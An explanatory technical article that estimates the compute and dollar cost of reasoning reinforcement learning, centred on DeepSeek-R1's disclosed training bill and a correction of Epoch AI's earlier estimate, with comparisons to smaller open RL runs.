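# The compute cost of reasoning reinforcement learning compared with AI training budgets of 2020 to 2023

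## How reasoning RL works and how its compute is counted

Reasoning models are language models that write out many intermediate steps before they give an answer. OpenAI released o1, the first to become widely known, in September 2024, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described how it built its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Both companies further trained an existing language model by reinforcement learning (RL), a method based on trial and reward. This extra stage looks cheap, since DeepSeek put the chip time for all of it at $294,000. Could laboratories have afforded it years before 2024, and if so, what held the method back?

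### Two stages of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. The result, before any RL, is called a base model. Its training text includes a great deal of mathematics and computer code, but it has been trained only to predict that text, not to reach correct answers.

Reasoning RL supplies the missing reward by having the model attempt problems and a program check its final answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. According to a 2025 primer from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, DeepSeek's version rewards only the right answer, not sensible steps along the way. The method therefore works best where answers are easy to check, as in competition mathematics and programming exercises. Laboratories often add supervised fine-tuning (further training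 on written example answers) between pretraining and reasoning RL. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero, its first reasoning model.

### One step of RL

Reasoning RL repeats a short cycle, often thousands of times. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle and surveys attempts to make it more efficient.

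The training program draws a batch of problems, and the current model writes several complete answers to each. An answer together with its reasoning is called a rollout. Rollouts on the same problem differ because the model picks its words with some randomness. DeepSeek drew 32 problems per step and generated 16 rollouts for each, or 512 in all. The program then checks the answers. For mathematics, DeepSeek asked the model to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming, it used test cases to check the code.

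The update comes last. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each rollout only with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, and a correct rollout earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, so training gives more weight to a rare success. Many implementations, including DeepSeek's, also keep a frozen earlier copy of the model, called the reference model, and penalise the new version for drifting too far from it.

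What if all 16 rollouts earn the same reward? Every advantage is then zero and the group teaches the model nothing, although, as Gholipour and colleagues note, it has used up its full share of generation. How often this happens depends on the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that are correct (pass@1). A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem with pass rate p and independent attempts,

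pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a pass rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no correct rollout. At a pass rate of 10%, the share of such groups drops to about 19%. A weak base model therefore makes RL more expensive than prices alone show, because most of the rollouts produce no learning.

RL can raise pass@1 more than pass@16. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on chess games and then ran RL on chess puzzles. Pass@1 kept rising with more RL, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models.

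### Counting the arithmetic

The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. To process a token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up. That is 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about 4 more. Hence the standard estimate:

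pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In RL the model first generates each token, for 2 FLOP per parameter, and then trains on it, for 6:

RL FLOP ≈ 8 × parameters × rollout tokens

Scoring the rollouts with a reference model takes one more forward pass and brings the multiplier to 10. Shen and colleagues give the multiplier both with and without a reference model, and *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) uses the same count of 2 per forward token and 6 per trained token. RL therefore needs only a third more arithmetic per token than pretraining, or two thirds more with a reference model. When an RL stage uses far fewer FLOP than pretraining, it is because it processes far fewer tokens.

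The multiplier of 8 is a rule of thumb that leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the text before it. Attention takes more compute as the text grows, and *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, adds a separate term for it. The size of the omission depends on the model's design. In January 2025, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI calculated that attention in DeepSeek-V3, the base model under R1, needs as much arithmetic as the parameters do once the context reaches about 5,000 tokens. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the threshold is about 50,000 tokens. Erdil's formula for R1 also uses 8 FLOP, but it counts 4 for generation, including attention, and 4 for the backward pass. The agreement is therefore partly a coincidence, and either formula could easily be off by about a quarter.

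Counting the wrong parameters causes a larger error. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which most of the network consists of parallel blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters for that model, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. In most of its layers, a scoring rule picks 8 of 256 blocks for each token, and one further block handles every token. The formulas should use the active count, because using the total would overstate DeepSeek-V3's arithmetic by a factor of about 18. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, so the same mistake would overstate its arithmetic by a factor of about 27. Using only some of the parameters for each token saves arithmetic but not memory, because the chips still have to hold all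 of them.

### Why FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars disagree

A FLOP count measures work, whereas a GPU-hour is one processor in use for one hour, however busy it is. The link between them is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a run achieves:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

In pretraining, the chip can work on all the tokens of a document at once, which keeps its arithmetic units fairly busy. Even so, Erdil estimated that DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used only about 23% of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Generation uses much less, because the model writes one token at a time, each depending on the last, and the chip must fetch the parameters from memory again for every token.

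For example, the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, can do about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and read about 2 × 10¹² bytes per second from memory. If a model has 1 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, the chip needs about a millisecond to read them once, but less than a hundredth of that to do the arithmetic for one token. When the chip generates a single rollout, its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

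Generating many rollouts together reduces this problem, because they share each reading of the parameters. On these figures, about 150 at once would balance memory and arithmetic if only the parameters had to be read. But each rollout also has its own cache of earlier text, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies loading these caches and the parameters as the main limit on speed. Even so, increasing the rollouts per problem from 16 to 512 on the same hardware raised output in *BroRL* (2025) from 36.5 to 72.4 samples a second. Adding chips helps less. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports a gain of at most 1.2 times from doubling their number.

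Rollouts also vary in length, and in the simplest set-up the update cannot start until the longest one has finished. By the formula, generation accounts for 2 of every 8 FLOP, or 25%, but it takes a far higher share of the time. Gholipour and colleagues collect earlier measurements in which generation took from about 70% to over 90% of a step's time. In their own measurements, which used shorter answers, it took 49% and 58%.

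*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the hardware split between generation and training. For the reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, 20 machines with H100 chips generated rollouts and 8 did the training, and those 8 spent 75% of their time waiting for data. If every generated token was also used in training (an assumption made here), the generating machines did a third of the trainers' arithmetic on two and a half times the hardware. Each generating machine therefore did less than a seventh as much arithmetic per hour as a training machine, even though the training machines were idle most of the time.

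Published utilisation figures for RL need careful reading for the same reason. *Planner-R1* (2025) calculates its FLOP totals from the utilisation that VERL, a widely used RL program, reports, and warns that this figure covers only the updates, leaving out generation and reference scoring.

Dollar costs are usually GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price. DeepSeek assumed $2 per H800 GPU-hour for both V3 and R1. Other developers may own their chips or rent them at a different time, and the amount of arithmetic done in an hour varies by chip. FLOP is the most consistent unit for comparisons across several years because it doesn't depend on chips or prices. However, comparing FLOP understates how much developers paid for RL relative to pretraining.

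### A worked example in all three units

RL on the same 1-billion-parameter model, with 100,000 rollouts of 2,000 tokens each and no reference model, would involve 200 million tokens. At 8 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, the total is 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The chip inputs come from a cost appendix to *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026): an A100 at $1.50 an hour, with a peak of 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation in training. The appendix assumes a lower utilisation for rollouts, and the table uses three values. Pretraining the same model on 20 billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 269 A100 GPU-hours and $403 at 40% utilisation. All the results are calculated from these assumptions and don't describe an actual run.

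| Utilisation during generation | RL FLOP | A100 GPU-hours | Cost | RL as a share of pretraining GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 | $5 | 1.3% |
| 5% | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9.9 | $15 | 3.7% |
| 1% | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 38.5 | $58 | 14% |

The RL stage uses the same number of FLOP in every row of the table, equal to 1.3% of pretraining, but its cost varies more than tenfold. The table understates that cost because it leaves out the time training chips spend idle while they wait for rollouts.

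### What a published training cost leaves out

A figure for "training cost" normally covers the final, successful run. Several other expenses tend to fall outside it:

- Experiments and failed runs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes earlier research and trial runs in so many words, and DeepSeek's bill for R1 has no entry for its preparatory work with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s. For Olmo 3, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, put development at 82% of GPU-hours.
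- The base model. DeepSeek's $294,000 starts from a finished DeepSeek-V3.
- Data. The Olmo 3 developers spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD's MI250X chips to produce training data and weed out problems that were too easy for RL. Morrison and colleagues report these separately, because an hour on that chip does not equal an hour on an H100.
- Grading. A rule that compares two numbers costs almost nothing, but a second model acting as judge can cost more than the RL itself. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained a model to write interactive web pages, generation and updates took about 26.7 B200 GPU-hours. A version that ran the judge on the same eight chips took about 192.
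- Lost work. When a machine failed during the RL run for Beam, a model from the company Reflection, the interrupted rollouts had to start again from the prompt. GPU-hour totals can include such losses, but estimates built up from token counts miss them.
- Salaries and overheads, which Erdil's estimate for R1 also excludes.

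## What the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 cost

DeepSeek's $294,000 paid for two models, R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero came first and tested what RL alone could do with V3's base model. It was good at mathematics, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. DeepSeek trained R1, the model meant for the public, through a longer process that reused R1-Zero's outputs and alternated fine-tuning with RL.

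DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without a cost figure, so outsiders had to estimate one. The company published its own numbers in September 2025 with the peer-reviewed version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which refers readers to a supplement for the total. CTV News, in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, called that figure the first estimate of R1's training costs that the company had released. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to clarify technical details. With the published settings, one can count R1-Zero's rollouts and check the earlier estimates against them.

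### From the base model to R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each of which updated the model once on 512 rollouts. It generated the rollouts in rounds of 8,192 and split each round at random into 16 batches, one per step, so the run needed 650 rounds. DeepSeek limited rollouts to 32,768 tokens until about step 8,200, when it doubled the limit to 65,536. Accuracy and rollout length both jumped at that point.

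R1 took four further stages, and *DeepSeek-R1* includes test scores for the model after each of them:

1. DeepSeek collected several thousand reasoning examples, many of them R1-Zero outputs that V3 had rewritten and people had checked. It fine-tuned the base model on these to get a model called Dev1.
2. It ran RL on Dev1 with the same batch settings as for R1-Zero, plus a reward for staying in one language. This gave Dev2.
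3. It had the model from this RL stage answer a large set of problems, kept the correct and readable answers, and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation. Fine-tuning the base model afresh on the full set of about 800,000 examples gave Dev3.
4. It ran a last 1,700 steps of RL on Dev3. The final 400 steps also used general requests, which reward models (models trained to score answers) graded for helpfulness and harmlessness.

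| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Codeforces rating (programming) | IF-Eval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6% |
| Dev1 | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% |
| Dev2 | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0% |
| Dev3 | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% |

R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on competition mathematics. The extra training stages mostly improved other abilities. R1 followed instructions far better, and its competitive programming rating was almost 600 points higher. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, it scored lower than R1-Zero, at 71.5% against 75.8%. R1-Zero's run is therefore more informative about what it cost to get a language model to reason, at least in mathematics.

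### The bill

DeepSeek divides the cost into three items and prices all of them at $2 per H800 GPU-hour:

| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero's run used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, a little over eight days. DeepSeek says R1 used the same chips for about four days, or roughly 80 hours. The 80-hour figure matches the 41,000 GPU-hours in the table, whereas four full days would come to about 49,000. The difference is worth $16,000, which is too little to matter here.

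Each step of R1-Zero's training took about 9.7 GPU-hours on average and cost about $19.50, or just under 4 cents per rollout. DeepSeek doesn't state how many steps the first RL stage of R1 took. If R1's steps took as many GPU-hours each as R1-Zero's, 41,000 GPU-hours would cover about 4,200 steps. Subtracting the last 1,700 leaves up to 2,500 for the first stage.

It is also unclear whether the 41,000 GPU-hours include the fine-tuning itself, but this makes little difference to the total. The 804,745 examples average 5,355 tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times, or 9 to 13 billion tokens in all. At V3's pretraining speed, that would take roughly 1,600 to 2,300 H800 GPU-hours and cost less than $5,000.

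### What R1-Zero's run achieved

The pass rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. These problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition in which every answer is a number. When DeepSeek took the most common answer among 16 attempts, the score reached 86.7%. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On MATH, an older set of competition problems in five grades of difficulty, accuracy on the hardest grade rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest grades levelled off early at 90% to 95%.

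Memorised answers are unlikely to account for much of R1-Zero's improvement. V3's pretraining text runs to July 2024, several months after the AIME 2024 competition, so it could include the problems. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but it concedes that this filter misses paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad (CNMO) is a better check because it took place after the cutoff, and R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it.

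The starting figure of 15.6% is the score of the raw base model. The chat version of V3 scored 39.2% on the same problems, and starting from that score would make the gain from RL look much smaller. But the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains that DeepSeek had already trained the chat version on outputs from an R1-series model, so its score includes some of the benefit of reasoning RL. Neither score shows how well the base model would have done after ordinary fine-tuning without R1 outputs.

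### The cost of the base model

R1-Zero began as a finished base model, DeepSeek-V3, which cost far more to train than the RL stage. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days and about 180,000 GPU-hours, so pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours in total and cost $5.328 million. Extending the length of text the model could handle, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000, took another 119,000 GPU-hours, more than R1-Zero's entire RL run.

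By the standard estimate, pretraining V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Independent calculations support DeepSeek's reported costs, which some commentators in early 2025 suspected were understated. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general scaling formulas to V3 and arrives at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI thought the reported GPU-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design, and attributed this to the difficulty of training mixtures of experts efficiently. Chips in such a run spend much of their time passing data to one another.

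Measured against the 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining, R1-Zero's RL cost 3.8% as much and the whole R1 project 5.5%.

### Erdil's estimate, and the settings that came out later

Eight months before DeepSeek published its bill, Erdil had tried to work out the cost from the first version of the R1 paper. That version contained charts of R1-Zero's progress, from which Erdil inferred about 8,000 steps and an average rollout of about 4,000 tokens. It gave no batch size. Erdil therefore borrowed one from earlier DeepSeek work, 1,024 questions per step with 64 answers to each, and multiplied everything out:

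8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP

This was about a fifth of the compute used for V3's pretraining. If the chips were as busy during RL as during pretraining, the RL stage would have cost about $1 million. As a cross-check, Erdil priced the roughly 2 trillion generated tokens at DeepSeek's customer rates, which gave $2.2 million at the normal price and about $600,000 at the discounted one. The second RL stage could have doubled the total, but Erdil kept $1 million as the estimate for all of R1 and thought it was as likely to be too high as too low. He names the batch size as the largest source of uncertainty and says half as many questions per batch would be plausible.

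The true batch was smaller by a factor of 128.

| | Erdil's assumptions | DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Rollouts in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Cost | about $1 million (all of R1) | $202,000 |

R1-Zero therefore learned from about a hundredth of the rollouts that Erdil had assumed. The GPU-hours used also support the smaller count, independently of the published settings. During pretraining, each H800 processed about 1,540 tokens a second. To get through 2 trillion tokens in 101,000 GPU-hours, each chip would have had to process about 5,700 a second. It isn't credible that the chips ran at nearly four times their pretraining speed while generating the tokens as well as training on them.

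DeepSeek's figures imply different numbers of training questions for R1-Zero. At 32 questions a step, 10,400 steps draw a question 332,800 times. DeepSeek calls this 1.6 epochs, or passes through the training questions, which implies a set of 208,000, but it lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions for RL. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger collection than the one listed, or one of the numbers may be wrong. If the model made 1.6 passes through 80,000 questions, with 16 rollouts each, the total would be about 2 million rollouts instead of 5.3 million, and the correction to Erdil's estimate would be even larger.

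### The corrected FLOP count

The number of rollouts is now fairly certain, but the FLOP count also depends on their average length, which rises throughout the run in the paper's chart. Erdil read an average of 4,000 tokens off the January version of this chart, with about 8,000 by the end. The published run is about 2,200 steps longer, and DeepSeek doubled the length limit before those extra steps. If the first 8,200 steps averaged 4,000 tokens and the rest averaged 16,000, twice the level at which the shorter run ended, the average for the whole run would be about 6,500 tokens. An average of 10,000 would require the last 2,200 steps to average about 32,000 tokens, close to the old maximum. A range of 4,000 to 10,000 tokens should be wide enough.

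The fine-tuning data for R1 suggest similar lengths. The mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens and the programming examples about 7,400, although DeepSeek had filtered them for correct and readable answers.

The table applies both RL multipliers, 8 and 10 FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek used a reference model, so the higher figure in each cell is the better estimate. The last column uses 101,000 GPU-hours and the H800's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives as 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. All entries are calculated from these inputs; DeepSeek has not published a FLOP count for R1-Zero.

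| Average rollout | Tokens generated | RL FLOP | Share of V3's pretraining FLOP | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 21 billion | 0.6–0.8 × 10²² | 0.19–0.24% | 1.1–1.4% |
| 6,500 tokens | 35 billion | 1.0–1.3 × 10²² | 0.31–0.39% | 1.9–2.3% |
| 10,000 tokens | 53 billion | 1.6–2.0 × 10²² | 0.48–0.60% | 2.9–3.6% |

R1-Zero's RL took on the order of 10²² FLOP, well under 1% of the compute used to train its base model. This conclusion holds even with fairly large errors in the inputs. Rollouts would have had to average about 16,700 tokens over the entire run for the share to reach 1%. Adding the 2 FLOP that Erdil included for attention raises the middle row only from 0.39% to 0.47%.

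R1's own training stages used less compute than R1-Zero's. If they consisted of 4,200 RL steps with rollouts of the same average length as R1-Zero's, they and the fine-tuning together used about 0.7 or 0.8 × 10²² FLOP. The whole project would then total roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6% of pretraining compute.

### Why the shares differ so much

R1 used about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, but under 1% as many FLOP. The difference comes from utilisation. V3's pretraining achieved about 23% of the chips' peak by Erdil's calculation, while R1-Zero's RL achieved perhaps 2%. Measuring against the H800's lower peak for 16-bit arithmetic would raise the RL utilisation figures in the table by about half, to between 1.7% and 5.5%.

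Erdil considered such low utilisation but dismissed it as unrealistic. On the old FLOP estimate, utilisation of around 5% would have made RL as expensive as pretraining. R1-Zero's run was probably even less efficient than that, but it stayed cheap because it contained so few rollouts. Erdil's estimate for R1-Zero was nearly 50 times too high in FLOP (at an average of 6,500 tokens) but only about five times too high in dollars, because Erdil also overestimated the efficiency of the chips by a factor of about ten, which cancelled out most of the error.

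The timing suggests why the RL stage used its chips inefficiently. It ran 650 rounds in 198 hours, so a round of generating, scoring and updating took 18 minutes on average. DeepSeek served R1 to customers at about 50 tokens a second. At that speed, a rollout that ran to the first length limit would take 11 minutes, and one that ran to the later limit would take 22. Some of the 8,192 rollouts in a round were probably that long and kept the other chips waiting. DeepSeek tried to reduce the wait by having the model guess several tokens ahead, which speeds up the longest rollouts in particular, so the actual times were presumably shorter than these estimates. The phases also ran one after another. After generating, the system moved the model out of the chips' memory before the next phase loaded its own copy.

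DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to create the fine-tuning data, mostly for generation. The reasoning examples it kept total about 4 billion tokens, or 225 tokens per second per GPU, and the true speed must have been higher because DeepSeek discarded many answers. By comparison, R1-Zero's run processed about 95 tokens per second per GPU, including the time for updates, at an average response length of 6,500 tokens.

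R1-Zero's utilisation may have been unusually low. Denain and Wu, who estimate training costs for several AI companies, assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for RL in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. R1-Zero falls below the first range and near the bottom of the second. DeepSeek was running RL at this scale for the first time, and a more experienced lab could probably have done the same computation in fewer GPU-hours.

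### Has Epoch AI revised its figure?

Epoch AI apparently hasn't corrected the estimate. Erdil's article had no correction as of November 2025, two months after DeepSeek's disclosure, and Denain and Wu's March 2026 article doesn't revisit it. Other Epoch AI articles had already repeated the estimate. *The promise of reasoning models* gives the $1 million figure, and Josh You's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives both the 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the comparison with a fifth of V3's pretraining. Both appeared before the disclosure, so they could not have used the better numbers.

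You's article also used Erdil's estimate. OpenAI has not published how much compute o1's RL used, and the article took R1 as a possible baseline because the two models had similar test scores. Erdil's figure put R1's RL a little over two orders of magnitude below the largest training runs of the time, which exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. This gap was one of the article's reasons for expecting reasoning RL to reach the size of the largest runs soon and then grow more slowly. With the corrected count, the gap is about four orders of magnitude. The compute used for o1's RL remains uncertain, since OpenAI may have used a larger model and many more rollouts, but R1 no longer supports a high estimate.

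The dollar figures have held up better. Josh You quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in January 2025 that companies were still spending little on the RL stage and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. R1's $294,000 is within that range.

### What the $294,000 does not cover

Including V3's pretraining and context-length extension brings the total to about $5.86 million. A laboratory starting from nothing in 2025 would have needed that full amount for its final runs, while one that already owned a comparable base model would have needed only the $294,000.

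R1 also drew on other DeepSeek models whose costs are reported elsewhere or not at all. V3's chat version rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning for the first fine-tuning stage and judged some of the answers for the second. An older model, V2.5, wrote programs that generated test cases for the more than 7,600 programming problems DeepSeek had gathered from two competition sites. The reward models for helpfulness and safety also needed training, but a generous estimate for this is only about 350 GPU-hours. It assumes that all 238,000 answers were the maximum 8,192 tokens long and were processed at V3's pretraining speed.

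The cost of the preparatory runs on the 30-billion-parameter model is harder to estimate. DeepSeek writes that their promising results gave it the confidence to scale up, but it doesn't disclose how many there were, how long they took, or whether the model used all its parameters for each token. If the model did, a rollout would have needed about four fifths as much arithmetic as one of the same length from V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, and a handful of long trials could have cost about as much as the $202,000 R1-Zero run.

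The $294,000 also excludes pay. The R1 paper lists well over a hundred authors, including 18 core contributors. Paying those 18 an average of about $16,300 each would cost another $294,000. The figure also leaves out pay for the annotators who rewrote reasoning examples in a more natural style and checked the models' versions of them.

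## What smaller and later open RL runs cost

R1 is one large model from one company, so its cost alone can't establish what reasoning RL usually costs. Other developers soon published figures. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one of the earliest, reproduced the R1-Zero experiment at a small scale and could be repeated for under $30. In February 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues announced DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model whose RL cost about $4,500. Three companies then documented RL on larger models: Microsoft in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), and China's MiniMax in *MiniMax-M1* (2025).

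Some reports from 2026 list GPU-hours for each training stage. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted existing models to Cantonese in *CantoneseLLM v2*, and Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) adapted one existing model to eight Indian languages in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*.

The table covers only the RL stage and includes R1-Zero for comparison. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from published ones. The calculated dollar amounts assume DeepSeek's rate of $2 per chip-hour for every chip, and MiniMax's chip-hours are 512 chips multiplied by three weeks.

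| Run | Starting model | RL chip-hours | RL cost | Training tasks | Change during RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5 3B, a base model | not published | under $30 | number puzzles | learned to search and check its work |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5B model trained on R1's answers | 3,800 A100 | $4,500 | competition mathematics | AIME 2024: 28.8% to 43.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14B model trained on o3-mini's answers | not published | not published | mathematics | AIME 2025: 63.1% to 78.0% |
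| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 253B model trained on R1's answers | 140,000 H100 | $280,000* | science | GPQA Diamond: 66.4% to 76.0% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 456B mixture of experts, fine-tuned on long worked answers | 258,000 H800* | $534,700 | mathematics, programming, logic, general requests | AIME 2024: 68% to 80% |
| CantoneseLLM v2 (larger model) | adapted Qwen3 30B | 1,256 H100 | $2,500* | arithmetic, then six kinds of task | Cantonese test average: 64.2 to 73.2 |
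| Gnani-Evon v3.3 | adapted Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 763 H200 | $1,500* | four kinds of checkable task | better at mathematics and science, worse at answering in Indian languages |
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3, a base model | 101,000 H800 | $202,000 | checkable reasoning questions | AIME 2024: 15.6% to 77.9% |

The costs of these runs differ by a factor of more than 10,000, partly because the models differ in size. A low cost can also be misleading, because the run may have trained on a narrow task or started with a model that had already learned reasoning from another model.

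### Narrow tasks

TinyZero's main task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 7 and 25 can make 46 as 3 × 7 + 25. Pan and colleagues ran RL on base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The 3-billion-parameter model learned to try combinations, check the result and try again, while the 0.5-billion-parameter model failed to learn any reasoning. Pan reported in the thread announcing the project that the behaviour appeared in models with 1.5 billion parameters or more.

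The result matters because the models learned to search and check through RL alone, as R1-Zero had, with no worked examples to copy. But Countdown makes these skills unusually easy to learn. With three numbers, there are at most 192 expressions that use all of them (6 orders, 16 pairs of operations and 2 ways to place the brackets), so even blind guessing finds a solution about once in 200 attempts. A program can also generate as many puzzles as training needs and check each answer instantly. Pan and colleagues trained only on Countdown and multiplication, so the $30 cost covers learning just those two tasks.

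CantoneseLLM v2 allows a more direct comparison of narrow and broad RL, because its developers ran both on the same models. They first trained on GSM8K, a collection of primary-school arithmetic problems, to teach the models to use the output format and reason in Cantonese. For the larger model, this took 19,200 rollouts and 33 H100-hours. Training it next on six kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and following instructions, took three times as many rollouts (57,600) but 37 times as many H100-hours (1,223).

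Rollout length accounts for much of the gap. The developers raised the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens for the broader tasks. Rollouts averaged only about 3,700 tokens, but some ran to the limit, and the rest had to wait for them. Generation rose from 23% of the computing time in the arithmetic stage to 87% of a typical step in the later one. Before that stage, Cheng and colleagues had the model attempt every problem several times and found that it always failed on 28.0% of them and always succeeded on 18.4%. Dropping both groups eliminated nearly half of the rollouts.

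Narrow training can leave other abilities unchanged or make them worse. Microsoft's model, whose RL used only mathematics problems, gained 15 points on AIME 2025, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, went from 53.8% to 53.1%. The Indian-language model's rewards did not depend on which language it answered in. When it extracted answers from Indian-language texts, the share it gave in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. An experimental version with a reward for the right language avoided this, so the problem came from the choice of rewards, but fixing it required another RL run.

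A very cheap RL run may improve a model very little. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a study whose computing cost $8.69 in total. The study trained a model to diagnose failures in AI training runs, and supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. Sixty steps of RL then added 0.22 points on familiar kinds of problem, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. This is probably because the fine-tuned model made the same mistakes in every attempt, which left GRPO little to learn from.

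### Reasoning borrowed by distillation

DeepScaleR started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, meaning it was trained on the stronger model's outputs. It already solved 28.8% of AIME 2024 before Luo and colleagues did any training, almost twice the score of DeepSeek-V3's base model, which is hundreds of times larger. Their training cost $4,500 and raised the score by another 14 points.

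Luo and colleagues also saved money by allowing only short rollouts at first. They raised the limit to 16,000 tokens after 1,040 steps and to 24,000 after 1,520. They estimated that following DeepSeek's procedure directly, with about 8,000 steps and a limit of at least 32,000 tokens, would take at least 70,000 A100-hours even for a model this small. That is 18 times what they used, and would cost about $83,000 at the same hourly price. The difference includes savings from both the distilled start and the shorter rollouts, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The 70,000-hour figure is also uncertain because they estimated it months before DeepSeek published its batch size.

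Microsoft relied even more heavily on a teacher model. Abdin and colleagues collected over 1.4 million problems, had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions, and fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on 16 billion tokens. They then ran RL for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem, or about 46,000 rollouts in all. Longer RL training brought no further gain, which they took as a sign that the fine-tuned model was already near the limit of its performance. They picked the version with the best score on AIME 2024, so that score is biased upwards. AIME 2025 is the fairer test because the competition took place after they had finalised the training data.

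This RL stage took little compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming an average rollout of 10,000 tokens and 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With the RL multiplier of 10 instead of 6, the total is about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Even at 2% utilisation, that would take about 900 H100-hours and cost $1,800. The fine-tuning needed about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP by the standard estimate, or 20 times as much, excluding the compute o3-mini used to write the solutions.

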